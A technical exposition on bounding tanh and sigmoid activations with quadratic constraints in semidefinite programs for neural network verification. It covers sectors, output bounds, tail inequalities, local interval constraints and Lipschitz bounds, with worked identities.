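Both networks compute the same function. The vector z of inputs, post-activations and the constant 1 in the sigmoid network is a fixed invertible matrix times the corresponding vector in the tanh network, so substituting one for the other in the matrix inequality M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0 does not affect whether it holds. If the constraints are translated too, a specification is therefore provable for the sigmoid network exactly when it is provable for the tanh network, with the same multipliers.

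The two-neuron example tanh(tanh(x)) shows the translation at work. Multiplying its output by 1/2 and adding 1/2 gives

1/2 + tanh(tanh(x))/2 = σ(4σ(2x) − 2).

The weight of 4 between the two sigmoid neurons corresponds to a weight of 1 between the two tanh neurons, and the bias of −2 disappears. For x in [−1, 1], the earlier proof showed that the second tanh output is between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid output is between 0 and 1. The true maximum of the tanh output is 0.642, so the true maximum of the sigmoid output is 0.642/2 + 1/2 = 0.821. The gap between the proven upper bound and the true maximum is the same fraction of the activation function's range in both versions.

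*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026), which concerns networks whose output solves a fixed-point equation, uses the same identity in computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds. A routine that computes tanh and its derivative with known error bounds can also compute the sigmoid, with half the error bound for the value and a quarter of the error bound for the derivative.

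The paper also derives a bound on how fast the sigmoid's derivative changes from the corresponding bound for tanh. It uses 2 for tanh and obtains 1/4 for the sigmoid, because differentiating tanh(v/2)/2 twice introduces a factor of 1/8. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* gives the exact maximum for the sigmoid as √3/18, about 0.096, so the bound of 1/4 is valid but about 2.6 times too large. The exact maximum for tanh is about 0.77, so the bound of 2 is too large by the same factor, which the change of variables preserves.

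### A slope range four times too wide

Published papers give different ranges for the sigmoid's slope. Newton and Papachristodoulou give [0, 0.25], while Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas list [0, 1]. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues also list [0, 1] in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced LipSDP, a semidefinite program for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. Two later papers that build on LipSDP, *ECLipsE* (2024) and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024), repeat the wider range.

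The wider range [0, 1] is also valid for the sigmoid, since a chord whose slope lies between 0 and 1/4 also has a slope between 0 and 1, so every proof based on it is sound. It is probably used because one statement then covers ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant, however, is 1/4, because the constant is by definition the smallest valid bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their review of the field, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correct the value of 1 given in a 2018 paper by Virmaux and Scaman. They derive 1/4 from σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and confirm it by searching numerically for the steepest point.

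Using the correct slope range takes no extra computation. The formulas in *ECLipsE* depend on the slope bounds α and β only through p = αβ and m = (α + β)/2. For the sigmoid, p stays at 0 and m changes from 1/2 to 1/8.

### What the wider range costs

The effect is clearest in the simplest sensitivity bound, which multiplies the norms of the weight matrices by the steepest slope of each activation layer. Luo and colleagues state this bound for any Lipschitz activation function. Many versions assume a steepest slope of 1 and leave the activation functions out of the product. For a sigmoid network, these versions omit a factor of 1/4 for each hidden layer. The resulting bound is 4 times what it would be with the correct slope for one hidden layer, 64 times for three and 1,024 times for five, on top of any looseness in the method itself.

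If a network has three hidden layers and four weight matrices, each with norm 3, the bound is 3⁴ = 81 with a slope of 1 and 81/64, or about 1.27, with a slope of 1/4. If the bound applies to the difference between two class scores, and that difference is 0.5 for some image, the image must move by at least 0.5 divided by the bound before the scores can change order. That distance is about 0.006 with a slope of 1 and 0.395 with a slope of 1/4.

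Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues consider the product bound trivial, and LipSDP usually improves on it considerably. But LipSDP cannot recover the lost factor if its input is the range [0, 1]. The change in the output of a network with three hidden layers has the form

Δf = W₃S₃W₂S₂W₁S₁W₀Δx,

where each S is a diagonal matrix of gains, one for every neuron in the layer. For the sigmoid these gains lie between 0 and 1/4. Taking 1/4 out of each S leaves gains between 0 and 1, multiplied by 1/64. When each neuron has its own multiplier, a LipSDP proof with the range [0, 1] covers every such choice of gains, so its bound is also 64 times larger than the one it would give with [0, 1/4]. There is no need to run the solver again, since dividing the old bound by 64 gives the same result.

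That shortcut fails for networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For a block of the form x + W₁σ(W₀x), the bound in the review by Luo and colleagues is 1 plus the bound for the second term. If both matrices have norm 2, the block's bound is 5 when σ has a maximum slope of 1, and 2 when the maximum is 1/4. Three such blocks in a row have bounds of 125 and 8, a ratio of about 16. The shortcut would instead divide 125 by 64, giving a bound just below 2. That is too low for some of these networks, because suitable weights and biases put all three sigmoids at their steepest point for the same input and produce a slope of 8.

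The wider range also weakens output bounds. For one sigmoid neuron with v in [−1, 1], the true outputs run from 0.269 to 0.731. The shifted sector [0, 1/4] bounds the output between 0.25 and 0.75, which is nearly exact. The shifted sector [0, 1] bounds it between −0.5 and 1.5, which is looser than the range of 0 to 1 that holds for any sigmoid input.

In a feedback system, using the wider range [0, 1] can make it impossible to prove that a stable system is stable. Consider the system whose next state is 3σ(x) − 1.5, where x is its current state. Its equilibrium is x = 0. With the shifted sector [0, 1/4], the next state is 3kx for some gain k between 0 and 1/4, so each step reduces |x| by at least a quarter and the state converges to 0 from every starting point. The range [0, 1] also allows k = 1, which would triple the state at every step, so stability can't be proved from that range alone.

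## What global constraints say about saturation

The sector and slope inequalities do not capture the levelling-off that defines a saturating function, even with the right constants. The line w = v satisfies both inequalities for tanh, so a proof that uses only these inequalities must also hold when every tanh in the network is replaced by the identity, which makes the network a linear function with no upper limit.

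At v = 3, the sector [0, 1] allows any w from 0 to 3, while tanh(3) is 0.995. At v = 100, it allows any w from 0 to 100.

Other global quadratic constraints do capture saturation, and some of them are close to the curve, even though they have to hold on its steep part as well as its flat part. Being global therefore does not alone explain this limitation.

### Output-bound constraints

Fazlyab and colleagues warn that sector and slope inequalities can be too conservative because they miss the limits on a function's values. Their remedy is a separate constraint for the range. If φ(v) always lies between l and u, then

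(w − l)(u − w) ≥ 0.

For tanh the constraint is 1 − w² ≥ 0, and for the sigmoid it is w(1 − w) ≥ 0. The input v does not appear, so the row and column for v in the matrix are zero. The constraint adds one unknown per neuron to the SDP.

The range could also be written as two linear inequalities, 1 − w ≥ 0 and 1 + w ≥ 0, but the quadratic version is stronger in the S-procedure. It implies the linear ones, because

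2(1 − w) = (1 − w²) + (1 − w)²,

and the same works for 1 + w. The reverse fails. A weighted sum of 1 − w and 1 + w has no w² term, so the remainder would have to supply −w², and a remainder that is never negative cannot do that.

An output bound helps only where the sector allows values outside the function's range. For tanh, the sector keeps |w| at or below 1 when |v| ≤ 1, so the output bound could not have improved the one-neuron example with v in [−1, 1]. For the sigmoid, the shifted sector stays inside the range when |v| ≤ 2.

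With larger inputs the improvement can be dramatic. In the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, the sector alone could prove no upper bound below 10.5 for x in [−10, 10]. With w₁ and w₂ for the two post-activations, the output bounds give

2 − (w₁ − w₂) = ½(1 − w₁²) + ½(1 − w₂²) + ½(1 − w₁)² + ½(1 + w₂)².

So for every x, w₁ − w₂ is at most 2 and the network's output is at most 1.5. The true maximum is about 1.02.

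### A feedback loop that stays bounded because of saturation

Consider a system whose state x changes at each step to

x⁺ = 0.5x + 2tanh(x).

Near the origin, tanh(x) is close to x, so the state grows by a factor of about 2.5 per step. Without saturation, it would keep growing at that rate, and a state starting at 0.01 would reach about 95 after ten steps. With saturation, the second term never exceeds 2 in absolute value.

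The natural way to prove that the state stays bounded is to find a positively invariant set. The 2021 tutorial by Fazlyab and colleagues defines this as a set that the state never leaves if it starts inside. The simplest candidate is an interval |x| ≤ c.

The sector [0, 1] is not enough to prove this for any c, because it allows w = x. That gives x⁺ = 2.5x, so a state at the edge of the interval would leave it. Adding slope restrictions doesn't help, since w = x satisfies those too.

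The output bound settles the question with c = 4. Writing w = tanh(x),

16 − (0.5x + 2w)² = 0.5(16 − x²) + 8(1 − w²) + (0.5x − 2w)².

Both sides equal 16 − 0.25x² − 2xw − 4w². If |x| ≤ 4, every term on the right is nonnegative, so |x⁺| ≤ 4. The multipliers are 0.5 on the input constraint and 8 on the output bound.

These multipliers are the only ones that work for these two constraints. If they are τ₁ and τ₂, the remainder is

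(τ₁ − 0.25)x² − 2xw + (τ₂ − 4)w² + 16 − 16τ₁ − τ₂.

Let a = τ₁ − 0.25 and b = τ₂ − 4. The remainder is nonnegative everywhere only if a and b are positive, ab ≥ 1 and 16a + b ≤ 8. But 16a + b ≥ 8√(ab) ≥ 8, so equality must hold throughout, which gives a = 0.25 and b = 4.

The result is also nearly exact. The system has equilibria where tanh(x) = x/4, at x = 0 and about ±3.997. An interval |x| ≤ c with c between 0 and 3.997 is not invariant, because a state at its edge moves outward. The interval in the proof is therefore less than 0.1% wider than the smallest invariant interval of this form with c > 0.

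Trajectories that start outside the interval converge to it. Since |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 2, the excess of |x| over 4 at least halves at every step. From x = 100, the next three states are at most 52, 28 and 16 in magnitude.

### A neuron that is on but may count as off

Adding the output bound shrinks the range allowed at v = 3 from [0, 3] to [0, 1]. The upper end is now close to tanh(3), but the constraints still allow a saturated neuron to output w = 0. Larger inputs do not narrow the range, which is [0, 1] for every v ≥ 1. For the sigmoid, the range is [0.5, 1] for every v ≥ 2.

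Saturation means that the output w of tanh stays between −1 and 1 and approaches ±1 for large inputs. The bound 1 − w² ≥ 0 expresses only the first property. The zero function also satisfies this bound, along with the sector [0, 1] and the slope restriction [0, 1]. Any proof that uses only these three kinds of constraint therefore still holds when tanh is replaced by the zero function or by a straight line clipped at ±1.

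In the feedback system, a state in [3, 5] stays there, because x⁺ increases with x, from 3.49 at x = 3 to about 4.5 at x = 5. The system can therefore store one bit as a state near 3.997 or near −3.997. The usual constraints are not enough to prove that the bit persists, because they allow w = 0 at x = 3, which would make the next state 1.5, outside the interval.

The same gap appears in the two-neuron network. At x = 10 both neurons are on, their outputs cancel, and the network outputs −0.5. The sector constraint and the output bound together allow any value from −1.5 to 0.5, because they allow either neuron to be off.

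The standard description of tanh is the sector [0, 1] together with the output bound. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* uses this pair as its generic baseline and finds that the resulting output intervals are 39% to 95% wider than those from constraints fitted to the curve.

### Sectors centred on the flat part

A sector centred at a point where tanh is nearly flat supplies the missing lower limit. Let w₀ = tanh(2), about 0.964, and require

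(w − w₀)(0.582(v − 2) − (w − w₀)) ≥ 0.

This is the sector [0, 0.582] whose lines cross at (2, w₀). It holds for every v because every chord from that point to the rest of the curve has a slope between 0 and 0.582. The steepest chord has slope 0.5816 and is tangent to the curve near v = −0.77. For v > 2, the constraint allows any w between w₀ and w₀ + 0.582(v − 2), so the neuron no longer counts as off.

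Rounding the constants can make the constraint false. With 0.58 in place of 0.582, it fails near v = −0.77, where it would require w ≥ −0.643 but tanh v is −0.647. The centre must also lie exactly on the curve, because at v = 2 the inequality forces w = w₀. Rounding w₀ to 0.964 therefore makes the constraint false at v = 2, though by less than 10⁻⁹. A rigorous proof would include a small constant on the left side to cover this error.

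Moving the centre changes where the constraint is useful:

| Centre | Sector | Lower limit on w at v = 1 | At v = 2 | At v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.762) | [0, 0.817] | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| (2, 0.964) | [0, 0.582] | 0.382 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| (3, 0.995) | [0, 0.440] | 0.115 | 0.555 | 0.995 |
| True value of tanh | | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.995 |

A sector centred further out gives a better limit for large inputs but a worse one for small inputs, so it makes sense to use several. Fazlyab and colleagues recommend bounding smooth activation functions by sectors at multiple points, and give the example of enclosing tanh in the intersection of three sectors. Since tanh is odd, each sector centred at a positive v has a mirror image. The mirror image of the sector at (2, w₀) limits w from above. At v = 1 it gives w ≤ 0.782, while the origin sector only gives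 w ≤ 1.

Newton and Papachristodoulou use two sectors for tanh and for the sigmoid, centred at inputs x_m and −x_m, where the user chooses x_m. They note that two sectors can follow the curve through its inflection point, which a single sector cannot, but require twice as many inequalities. The sectors depend on the range of the neuron's input, so they are not global.

The change of variables from tanh gives a matching constraint for the sigmoid, centred at (4, 0.982) with sector [0, 0.1455]. The upper slope is a quarter of the tanh value, 0.582.

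*Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "global offset sector" for a single range that holds around every point of the curve. For tanh, this is again the slope restriction [0, 1]. The narrower ranges in the table come from letting β depend on the centre.

Even the wide slope range [0, 1] would give w ≥ 0.964 for v ≥ 2 if its centre were fixed at (2, w₀), since tanh is increasing. But an SDP normally applies the slope restriction to two neurons of the network, whose outputs are both unknown. Fixing the second point amounts to adding an imaginary neuron whose input is always 2, and the new information is that its output is 0.964.

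### An inequality for the tail

No sector centred at a finite point can make w approach 1, because its lower limit stays at the height of its centre. A different quadratic constraint does this:

v(1 − w) ≤ 0.2785.

For positive v, the inequality gives w ≥ 1 − 0.2785/v, so the lower limit on w rises towards 1 as v grows, reaching 0.907 at v = 3. For negative v, the left side is negative, so the inequality always holds.

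The constant comes from a short calculation. Since 1 − tanh(v) = 2/(e²ᵛ + 1), setting u = 2v gives

v(1 − tanh v) = u/(eᵘ + 1).

The derivative of the right side is zero when (u − 1)eᵘ = 1, at u ≈ 1.2785. At that point eᵘ + 1 = ueᵘ, so the maximum is e⁻ᵘ, which equals u − 1, or about 0.27846. Rounding up gives 0.2785. The constraint touches the tanh curve at v ≈ 0.64.

This bound is already a standard lemma in control theory. *Globally Composite-Learning-Based Intelligent Fast Finite-Time Control for Uncertain Strict-Feedback Systems* (2023), which designs controllers for systems with unknown dynamics, states it as

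0 ≤ |v| − v·tanh(v/κ) ≤ 0.2785κ

for any v and any positive κ. With κ = 1, the upper bound combines the tail inequality with its mirror image, −v(1 + w) ≤ 0.2785. The absolute value means that the lemma itself is not quadratic, but the two separate inequalities are. The one for positive v has this matrix:

| | v | w | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **v** | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| **w** | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | −½ | 0 | 0.2785 |

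The sigmoid satisfies v(1 − w) ≤ 0.2785, with the same constant, because v(1 − σ(v)) = v/(eᵛ + 1), the function maximised above. The mirror-image constraint for negative inputs is −vw ≤ 0.2785.

The tail inequality also distinguishes tanh from softsign, v/(1 + |v|), which the usual constraints cannot do. For softsign with positive v, v(1 − w) equals v/(1 + v), which approaches 1 as v grows. The smallest valid constant is therefore 1, compared with 0.2785 for tanh, and the lower limit on w at v = 3 is only 0.667.

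### The loss comes from the choice of constraints

The next table compares the values of w that different global constraints allow. The last two columns both include the origin sector and the output bound. One adds the sectors centred at v = 2 and v = −2, and the other adds the two tail inequalities.

| v | tanh v | Origin sector | With output bound | With sectors at ±2 | With tail inequalities |
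|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.091 to 0.491 | 0.443 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.382 to 0.782 | 0.721 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.964 | 0.860 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.964 to 1 | 0.907 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.964 to 1 | 0.972 to 1 |

At v = 3, the allowed range shrinks from a width of 3 to 0.036 without any information about the neuron's input range. At v = 1, all six inequalities together allow only values from 0.721 to 0.782. So the two inequalities people usually choose cause most of the usual description's loss of information about saturation, and global constraints can do far better.

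Either added constraint answers the question about the stored bit. If x is at least 3, the tail inequality gives w ≥ 0.907, so the next state is at least 1.5 + 1.814 ≈ 3.31. The sector centred at v = 2 gives a lower bound of 3.42 instead. If x is also at most 5, the output bound keeps the next state below 5, since it is at most 2.5 + 2 = 4.5.

### What the solver can use

An SDP can prove less than the ranges in the table suggest, because the table lists only pairs (v, w) that individually satisfy the constraints. A multiplier proof is an identity between polynomials, so it stays true when we average both sides over several pairs. The proof therefore has to cover every mixture of pairs that satisfies the constraints on average, even when individual pairs violate them. In matrix terms, the SDP replaces v², vw and w² with separate unknowns, which are linked to v and w only by the condition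 that a matrix containing all five has no negative eigenvalue.

Take a neuron with v in [3, 5], written as (v − 3)(5 − v) ≥ 0. The origin sector then implies w ≥ 0. Now mix two pairs in equal parts, one near (4.87, 0.43) and the other near (2.88, −0.56). The second pair violates both the sector and the input constraint, but the first has just enough slack to make up for it, so both constraints hold on average. The output bound holds at each pair. The average of w is −1/16, so no choice of multipliers can prove a lower bound above −1/16. The following identity reaches exactly that value:

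w + 1/16 = ¼w(v − w) + (1/16)(v − 3)(5 − v) + (1/16)(v − 2w − 4)².

The same calculation for the other constraints gives these lower bounds on w. Every row includes the origin sector, the output bound and the input constraint. The true minimum is tanh(3), about 0.995.

| Added constraint | Lowest w that satisfies all of them | Lower bound the SDP proves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.063 |
| Sector [0, 0.582] centred at (2, 0.964) | 0.964 | 0.891 |
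| Tail inequality | 0.907 | 0.755 |
| Tail inequality and (v − 3)(1 − w) ≥ 0 | 0.907 | 0.907 |

The better constraints keep most of their advantage, but the relaxation costs the sector 0.07 and the tail inequality 0.15. The last row recovers the whole loss by adding the product of two linear facts, v ≥ 3 and w ≤ 1. The proof is then a plain sum:

3w − 3 + 0.2785 = (0.2785 − v + vw) + (v − 3)(1 − w).

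Multiplying constraints together goes beyond the ordinary S-procedure. Newton and Papachristodoulou treat that procedure as a special case of the Positivstellensatz, a theorem from algebraic geometry that also allows products of constraints and lets the multipliers be polynomials. Raising the multipliers' degree never makes the bound worse, but it makes the SDP larger. The product used here is still quadratic, so it adds only one multiplier.

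All these proofs also need some information about v. If v is at least 3 but has no upper limit, and the only other constraints are the origin sector and the output bound, the average of w can be arbitrarily close to −1, so the sector adds nothing to the output bound. For example, a mixture of (v, w) = (3, −1) with weight 95% and (77, 1) with weight 5% has an average w of −0.9. Both pairs satisfy v ≥ 3 and the output bound, and the sector holds on average. Making the second input larger and its weight smaller brings the average of w closer to −1. Combining the tail inequality with (v − 3)(1 − w) ≥ 0 avoids this problem, but that product still requires the lower limit of 3.

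In a network, limits on v have to be computed before the SDP runs. The tutorial by Fazlyab and colleagues suggests interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* turns such limits into quadratic constraints on both v and w, of the same form as (v − 3)(5 − v) ≥ 0.

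## Constraints that hold only on an interval

If a neuron's input v lies between known limits l and u, its constraints only have to hold on that interval, so they can follow the curve much more closely. The simplest case is a sector bounded by two lines through the origin, whose slopes are the smallest and largest values of tanh(v)/v on the interval. This ratio is the same at v and −v and falls as v moves away from 0, so it is smallest at the end further from 0 and largest at the end nearer to 0, or at 0 if the interval contains it.

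| Interval [l, u] | Lower slope α | Upper slope β |
|---|---|---|
| Contains 0 | tanh(m)/m, where m is the larger of −l and u | 1 |
| Positive, 0 < l | tanh(u)/u | tanh(l)/l |
| Negative, u < 0 | tanh(l)/l | tanh(u)/u |

On [−1, 3], for example, the sector is [0.332, 1]. Fazlyab and colleagues use one formula for both positive and negative intervals, computing α from u and β from l. On [−4, −2] this gives α = 0.482 and β = 0.250, so the two are swapped. The mistake is harmless in a quadratic constraint, because swapping α and β leaves (w − αv)(βv − w) unchanged. It would matter in a method that uses the lines αv and βv as separate linear bounds. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) uses such bounds and treats positive and negative intervals separately. When an interval starts or ends at 0, a program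 also has to replace tanh(0)/0 with 1, the limit of tanh(v)/v as v approaches 0.

For inputs in [−b, b], the upper slope is always 1 and only the lower slope depends on b:

| b | Sector on [−b, b] | Smallest derivative on [−b, b] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.997, 1] | 0.990 |
| 1 | [0.762, 1] | 0.420 |
| 2 | [0.482, 1] | 0.071 |
| 5 | [0.200, 1] | 0.00018 |
| 20 | [0.050, 1] | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

With b = 0.1, the sector is about 300 times narrower than the global sector [0, 1], and the neuron is almost linear. With b = 20, the sector is only 5% narrower.

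This local sector still allows w = v, so it cannot improve the earlier bound of 1 for a tanh neuron with v in [−1, 1]. A local output bound can. Since tanh is increasing, w lies between tanh(l) and tanh(u), which gives

(w − tanh l)(tanh u − w) ≥ 0.

On [−1, 1] this becomes 0.580 − w² ≥ 0, so |w| ≤ 0.762, which is exact. Applying the same step to the second neuron of tanh(tanh(x)) gives its exact maximum, 0.642.

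### A saturated neuron with inputs between 2 and 4

On [2, 4], tanh rises only from 0.964 to 0.9993. The sector through the origin is [0.250, 0.482], which at v = 3 allows any w from 0.75 to 1.45. The global output bound lowers the upper limit to 1, but this still leaves a range of 0.25. The sector is loose because its edges are lines through the origin, which are much steeper than the nearly flat curve on this interval.

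A sector centred at (3, tanh 3) fits far better. Because tanh is concave for positive inputs, chords from the centre get flatter as their other end moves right, so the extreme slopes are those of the chords to v = 2 and v = 4, about 0.03103 and 0.00427. Rounding outwards to keep the constraint true gives the sector [0.0042, 0.0311]. Under this constraint, w must equal 0.995 at v = 3 and lie between 0.964 and 0.991 at v = 2.

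Yin and colleagues define such offset local sectors for any centre on the curve. Their explicit formula takes the flatter of the two end chords for α and sets β = 1, though they note that β can be made smaller. A saturated neuron needs the smaller β, because with β = 1 the constraint allows w = −0.005 at v = 2, so the neuron may count as off again. If the interval contains 0, the steepest chord can end inside the interval, where it is tangent to the curve, and β has to be computed at that point.

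For each constraint, the next table gives the lower bound on w obtained from an SDP that combines it with (v − 2)(4 − v) ≥ 0. The true minimum of w is tanh(2), about 0.964.

| Constraint | Values of w allowed at v = 3 | Lower bound the SDP proves |
|---|---|---|
| Global sector [0, 1] and output bound | 0 to 1 | −0.083 |
| Sector [0.250, 0.482] and output bound | 0.75 to 1 | 0.499 |
| Centred sector with β = 1 | 0.995 | −0.005 |
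| Centred sector [0.0042, 0.0311] | 0.995 | 0.964 |
| Local output bound | 0.964 to 0.9993 | 0.964 |

The proof for the tight centred sector is the one-neuron identity from the start of the subject with different slopes. Write s = v − 3 and t = w − tanh(3) for the distances from the centre, and let a and b be the lower and upper slopes. With τ = 2b/(b − a),

b² − t² = τ(t − as)(bs − t) + b²(1 − s²) + (τ − 1)(bs − t)².

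Here τ is about 2.3. All three terms on the right are nonnegative, so |t| ≤ b. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives τ = 2 and recovers the original identity.

The local output bound gives the same lower limit with less work. It also gives an upper limit of 0.9993, compared with 1.026 from the centred sector alone. But unlike the centred sector, it does not relate w to v, so a proof about a whole network can benefit from using both.

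The slope restriction also narrows on an interval, where the slope of any chord lies between the smallest and largest derivatives. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(v), which is smallest at the endpoint farther from 0. Its largest value is 1 if the interval contains 0, and otherwise its value at the nearer endpoint. On [2, 4] the slopes lie in [0.0013, 0.071], so a change in v within that interval changes w by at most a fourteenth of what the global range [0, 1] allows.

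### The same neuron as a sigmoid

The change of variables σ(v) = 1/2 + tanh(v/2)/2 turns the interval [2, 4] for tanh into [4, 8] for the sigmoid and divides every slope by 4.

| | Tanh, v in [2, 4] | Sigmoid, v in [4, 8] |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | 0.964 to 0.9993 | 0.982 to 0.9997 |
| Sector centred at (0, φ(0)) | [0.250, 0.482] | [0.0625, 0.1205] |
| Centre on the flat part | (3, 0.9951) | (6, 0.9975) |
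| Sector at that centre | [0.0043, 0.0310] | [0.0011, 0.0078] |
| Slope range | [0.0013, 0.0707] | [0.0003, 0.0177] |

These slopes are rounded to the nearest digit for comparison, so a proof would need slightly wider ranges. The sigmoid's largest slope on [4, 8] is again about a fourteenth of its global maximum, 1/4. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's derivative is close to eᵛ when the input v is large and negative. Once the neuron is saturated, moving an interval one unit further from 0 therefore divides the largest slope on it by about 2.7. For tanh the factor is about 7.4.

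### How to compute the intervals

The limits on v usually come from interval bound propagation. Yin and colleagues describe each interval by its centre c and its radius r, which is half its width. If a neuron computes v = y₁w₁ + … + yₙwₙ + b, then v lies within

|y₁|r₁ + … + |yₙ|rₙ

of y₁c₁ + … + yₙcₙ + b. An increasing activation function sends the ends of an input interval to the ends of the output interval, and the next layer starts from there.

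Take a network with two inputs, x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1], and two tanh neurons in its first layer:

v₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 2,  v₂ = 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 1.

1. The inputs have centres 1.5 and 0.5, and both have radius 0.5.
2. The centre of v₁ is 1.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 3 and its radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so v₁ lies in [2, 4]. In the same way, v₂ has centre 0.25 and radius 0.75, so it lies in [−0.5, 1].
3. Applying tanh to the ends puts w₁ in [0.964, 0.999] and w₂ in [−0.462, 0.762].
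4. A neuron in the second layer computes v₃ = 2w₁ − w₂. Its lower limit is 2(0.964) − 0.762 = 1.166 and its upper limit is 2(0.9993) + 0.462 = 2.461.

The first neuron is the saturated one above. The second has the sector [0.762, 1], and the third has [0.400, 0.706]. Every neuron now has its own α and β, which go into the SDP as fixed numbers.

The true range of v₃ is 1.229 to 2.452, so the computed interval is about 6% too wide. The computed lower limit combines the smallest w₁ (at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1) with the largest w₂ (at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1), but no single input produces both. Interval bound propagation does not account for this, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

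Intervals also have to be recomputed whenever the weights change. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) points out that this complicates training, because its stability condition depends on the weights both directly and through the local sectors.

### What happens in deeper networks

A network with two tanh neurons per layer and no biases shows how far the intervals can drift. If a layer's inputs are p and q, its pre-activations are p + q and q − p. Both network inputs range over [−0.1, 0.1].

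For small values, two consecutive layers turn (x, y) into about (2y, −2x), so pre-activations double every two layers. The bounds from interval bound propagation double at every layer, because the method allows p + q and q − p to reach their largest values at the same time. For a fixed sum a + b, tanh(a) + tanh(b) is largest when a = b, so an exact maximum of m in one layer becomes 2tanh(tanh(m)) two layers later.

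Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, instead derive the intervals from a ball of inputs with a given centre and radius. For each neuron, they compute the pre-activation at the centre and a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network before that neuron. The pre-activation can differ from its value at the centre by at most the Lipschitz bound times the radius. In the two-neuron network, each weight matrix has norm √2 and a ball of radius 0.141 contains all the inputs, so even the basic product bound gives usable intervals.

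| Layer | True largest v | Largest v, interval propagation | Largest v, product bound | Lower sector slope, true interval | Lower sector slope, interval propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.987 | 0.951 |
| 4 | 0.388 | 1.271 | 0.566 | 0.953 | 0.672 |
| 6 | 0.708 | 1.873 | 1.131 | 0.861 | 0.509 |
| 8 | 1.087 | 1.914 | 2.263 | 0.732 | 0.500 |

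By layer 6, the lower slope is 0.861 on the true interval but 0.509 on the interval from propagation, so propagation loses about 41% of the improvement over the global lower slope of 0. The product bound is tighter than propagation up to layer 6 and looser at layer 8. Both intervals are proved, so a verifier can use their intersection.

Interval propagation stops growing near 1.9 because of saturation. After the first layer, every incoming value lies in [−1, 1], so a pre-activation can never exceed the sum of the absolute weights plus the absolute bias, which is 2 here. In a wide layer the limit gives little protection. A neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.2 and no bias can have an interval as wide as [−20, 20], where the local sector is [0.05, 1] and the slope range is [0, 1] for all practical purposes. (Constraints fitted by computer, treated later, can still be tight on an interval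 of that size.)

Enlarging the input set has a similar effect. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues carry sector slopes through an entire bias-free network to get two straight lines through the origin that enclose its output. For a controller with one nonnegative input, the lines moved apart as the input interval grew. At [0, 12.2] the upper line reached a slope of −1.276, the limit beyond which their stability condition fails. The bounds took about half a millisecond to compute, so one can try many intervals quickly.

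### Why the intervals need their own proof

A local constraint is false for some inputs outside its interval, and the SDP cannot check whether inputs stay inside it. Suppose someone tests a tanh neuron on many inputs, sees only values of v between 2 and 4, and uses the centred sector [0.0042, 0.0311]. The SDP then certifies w ≥ 0.96. If an untested input gives v = 1, the true output is 0.762 and the certificate is wrong. The slope bound of 0.071 also fails, since the derivative at 1 is 0.420.

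Adding (v − 2)(4 − v) ≥ 0 to the SDP does not fix the proof, because the inequality restates the unproved assumption that 2 ≤ v ≤ 4. These bounds must come from a method that covers every permitted input, such as interval bound propagation with outward rounding.

Limits on v estimated by sampling can be too narrow, because sampling easily misses extreme cases. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) estimated the sensitivity of recurrent tanh networks, which feed their hidden state back in at each time step. Ten million random input pairs gave consistently lower estimates than a gradient-based search for the worst case, and the difference grew with the length of the input sequence.

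For a feedforward network, one pass through the layers is enough to find an interval containing each activation function's input. In a feedback loop, the output affects the next input, so the proof must also show that the state never leaves the set used to compute those intervals.

### Bounding sensitivity near a given input

Many Lipschitz methods still use one slope range for every neuron and every input. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) assumes the range [0, 1] for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, so its bound is the same whether or not the neurons are saturated.

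The network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5 shows what local ranges can add. Its global Lipschitz bound was 1. For x in [−0.5, 0.5], the two pre-activations lie in [0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, −0.5], so both neurons have slopes between 0.181 and 0.786. The slope of the network is the difference between the two, and it is at most 0.786 − 0.181 = 0.606 in absolute value (before rounding, 0.6057). An SDP can prove this bound. Let k and h be the middle and half the width of the slope range, and write Δwᵢ = kΔx + eᵢ. Each slope restriction then says that eᵢ² ≤ h²Δx², and

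4h²Δx² − (e₁ − e₂)² = 2(h²Δx² − e₁²) + 2(h²Δx² − e₂²) + (e₁ + e₂)².

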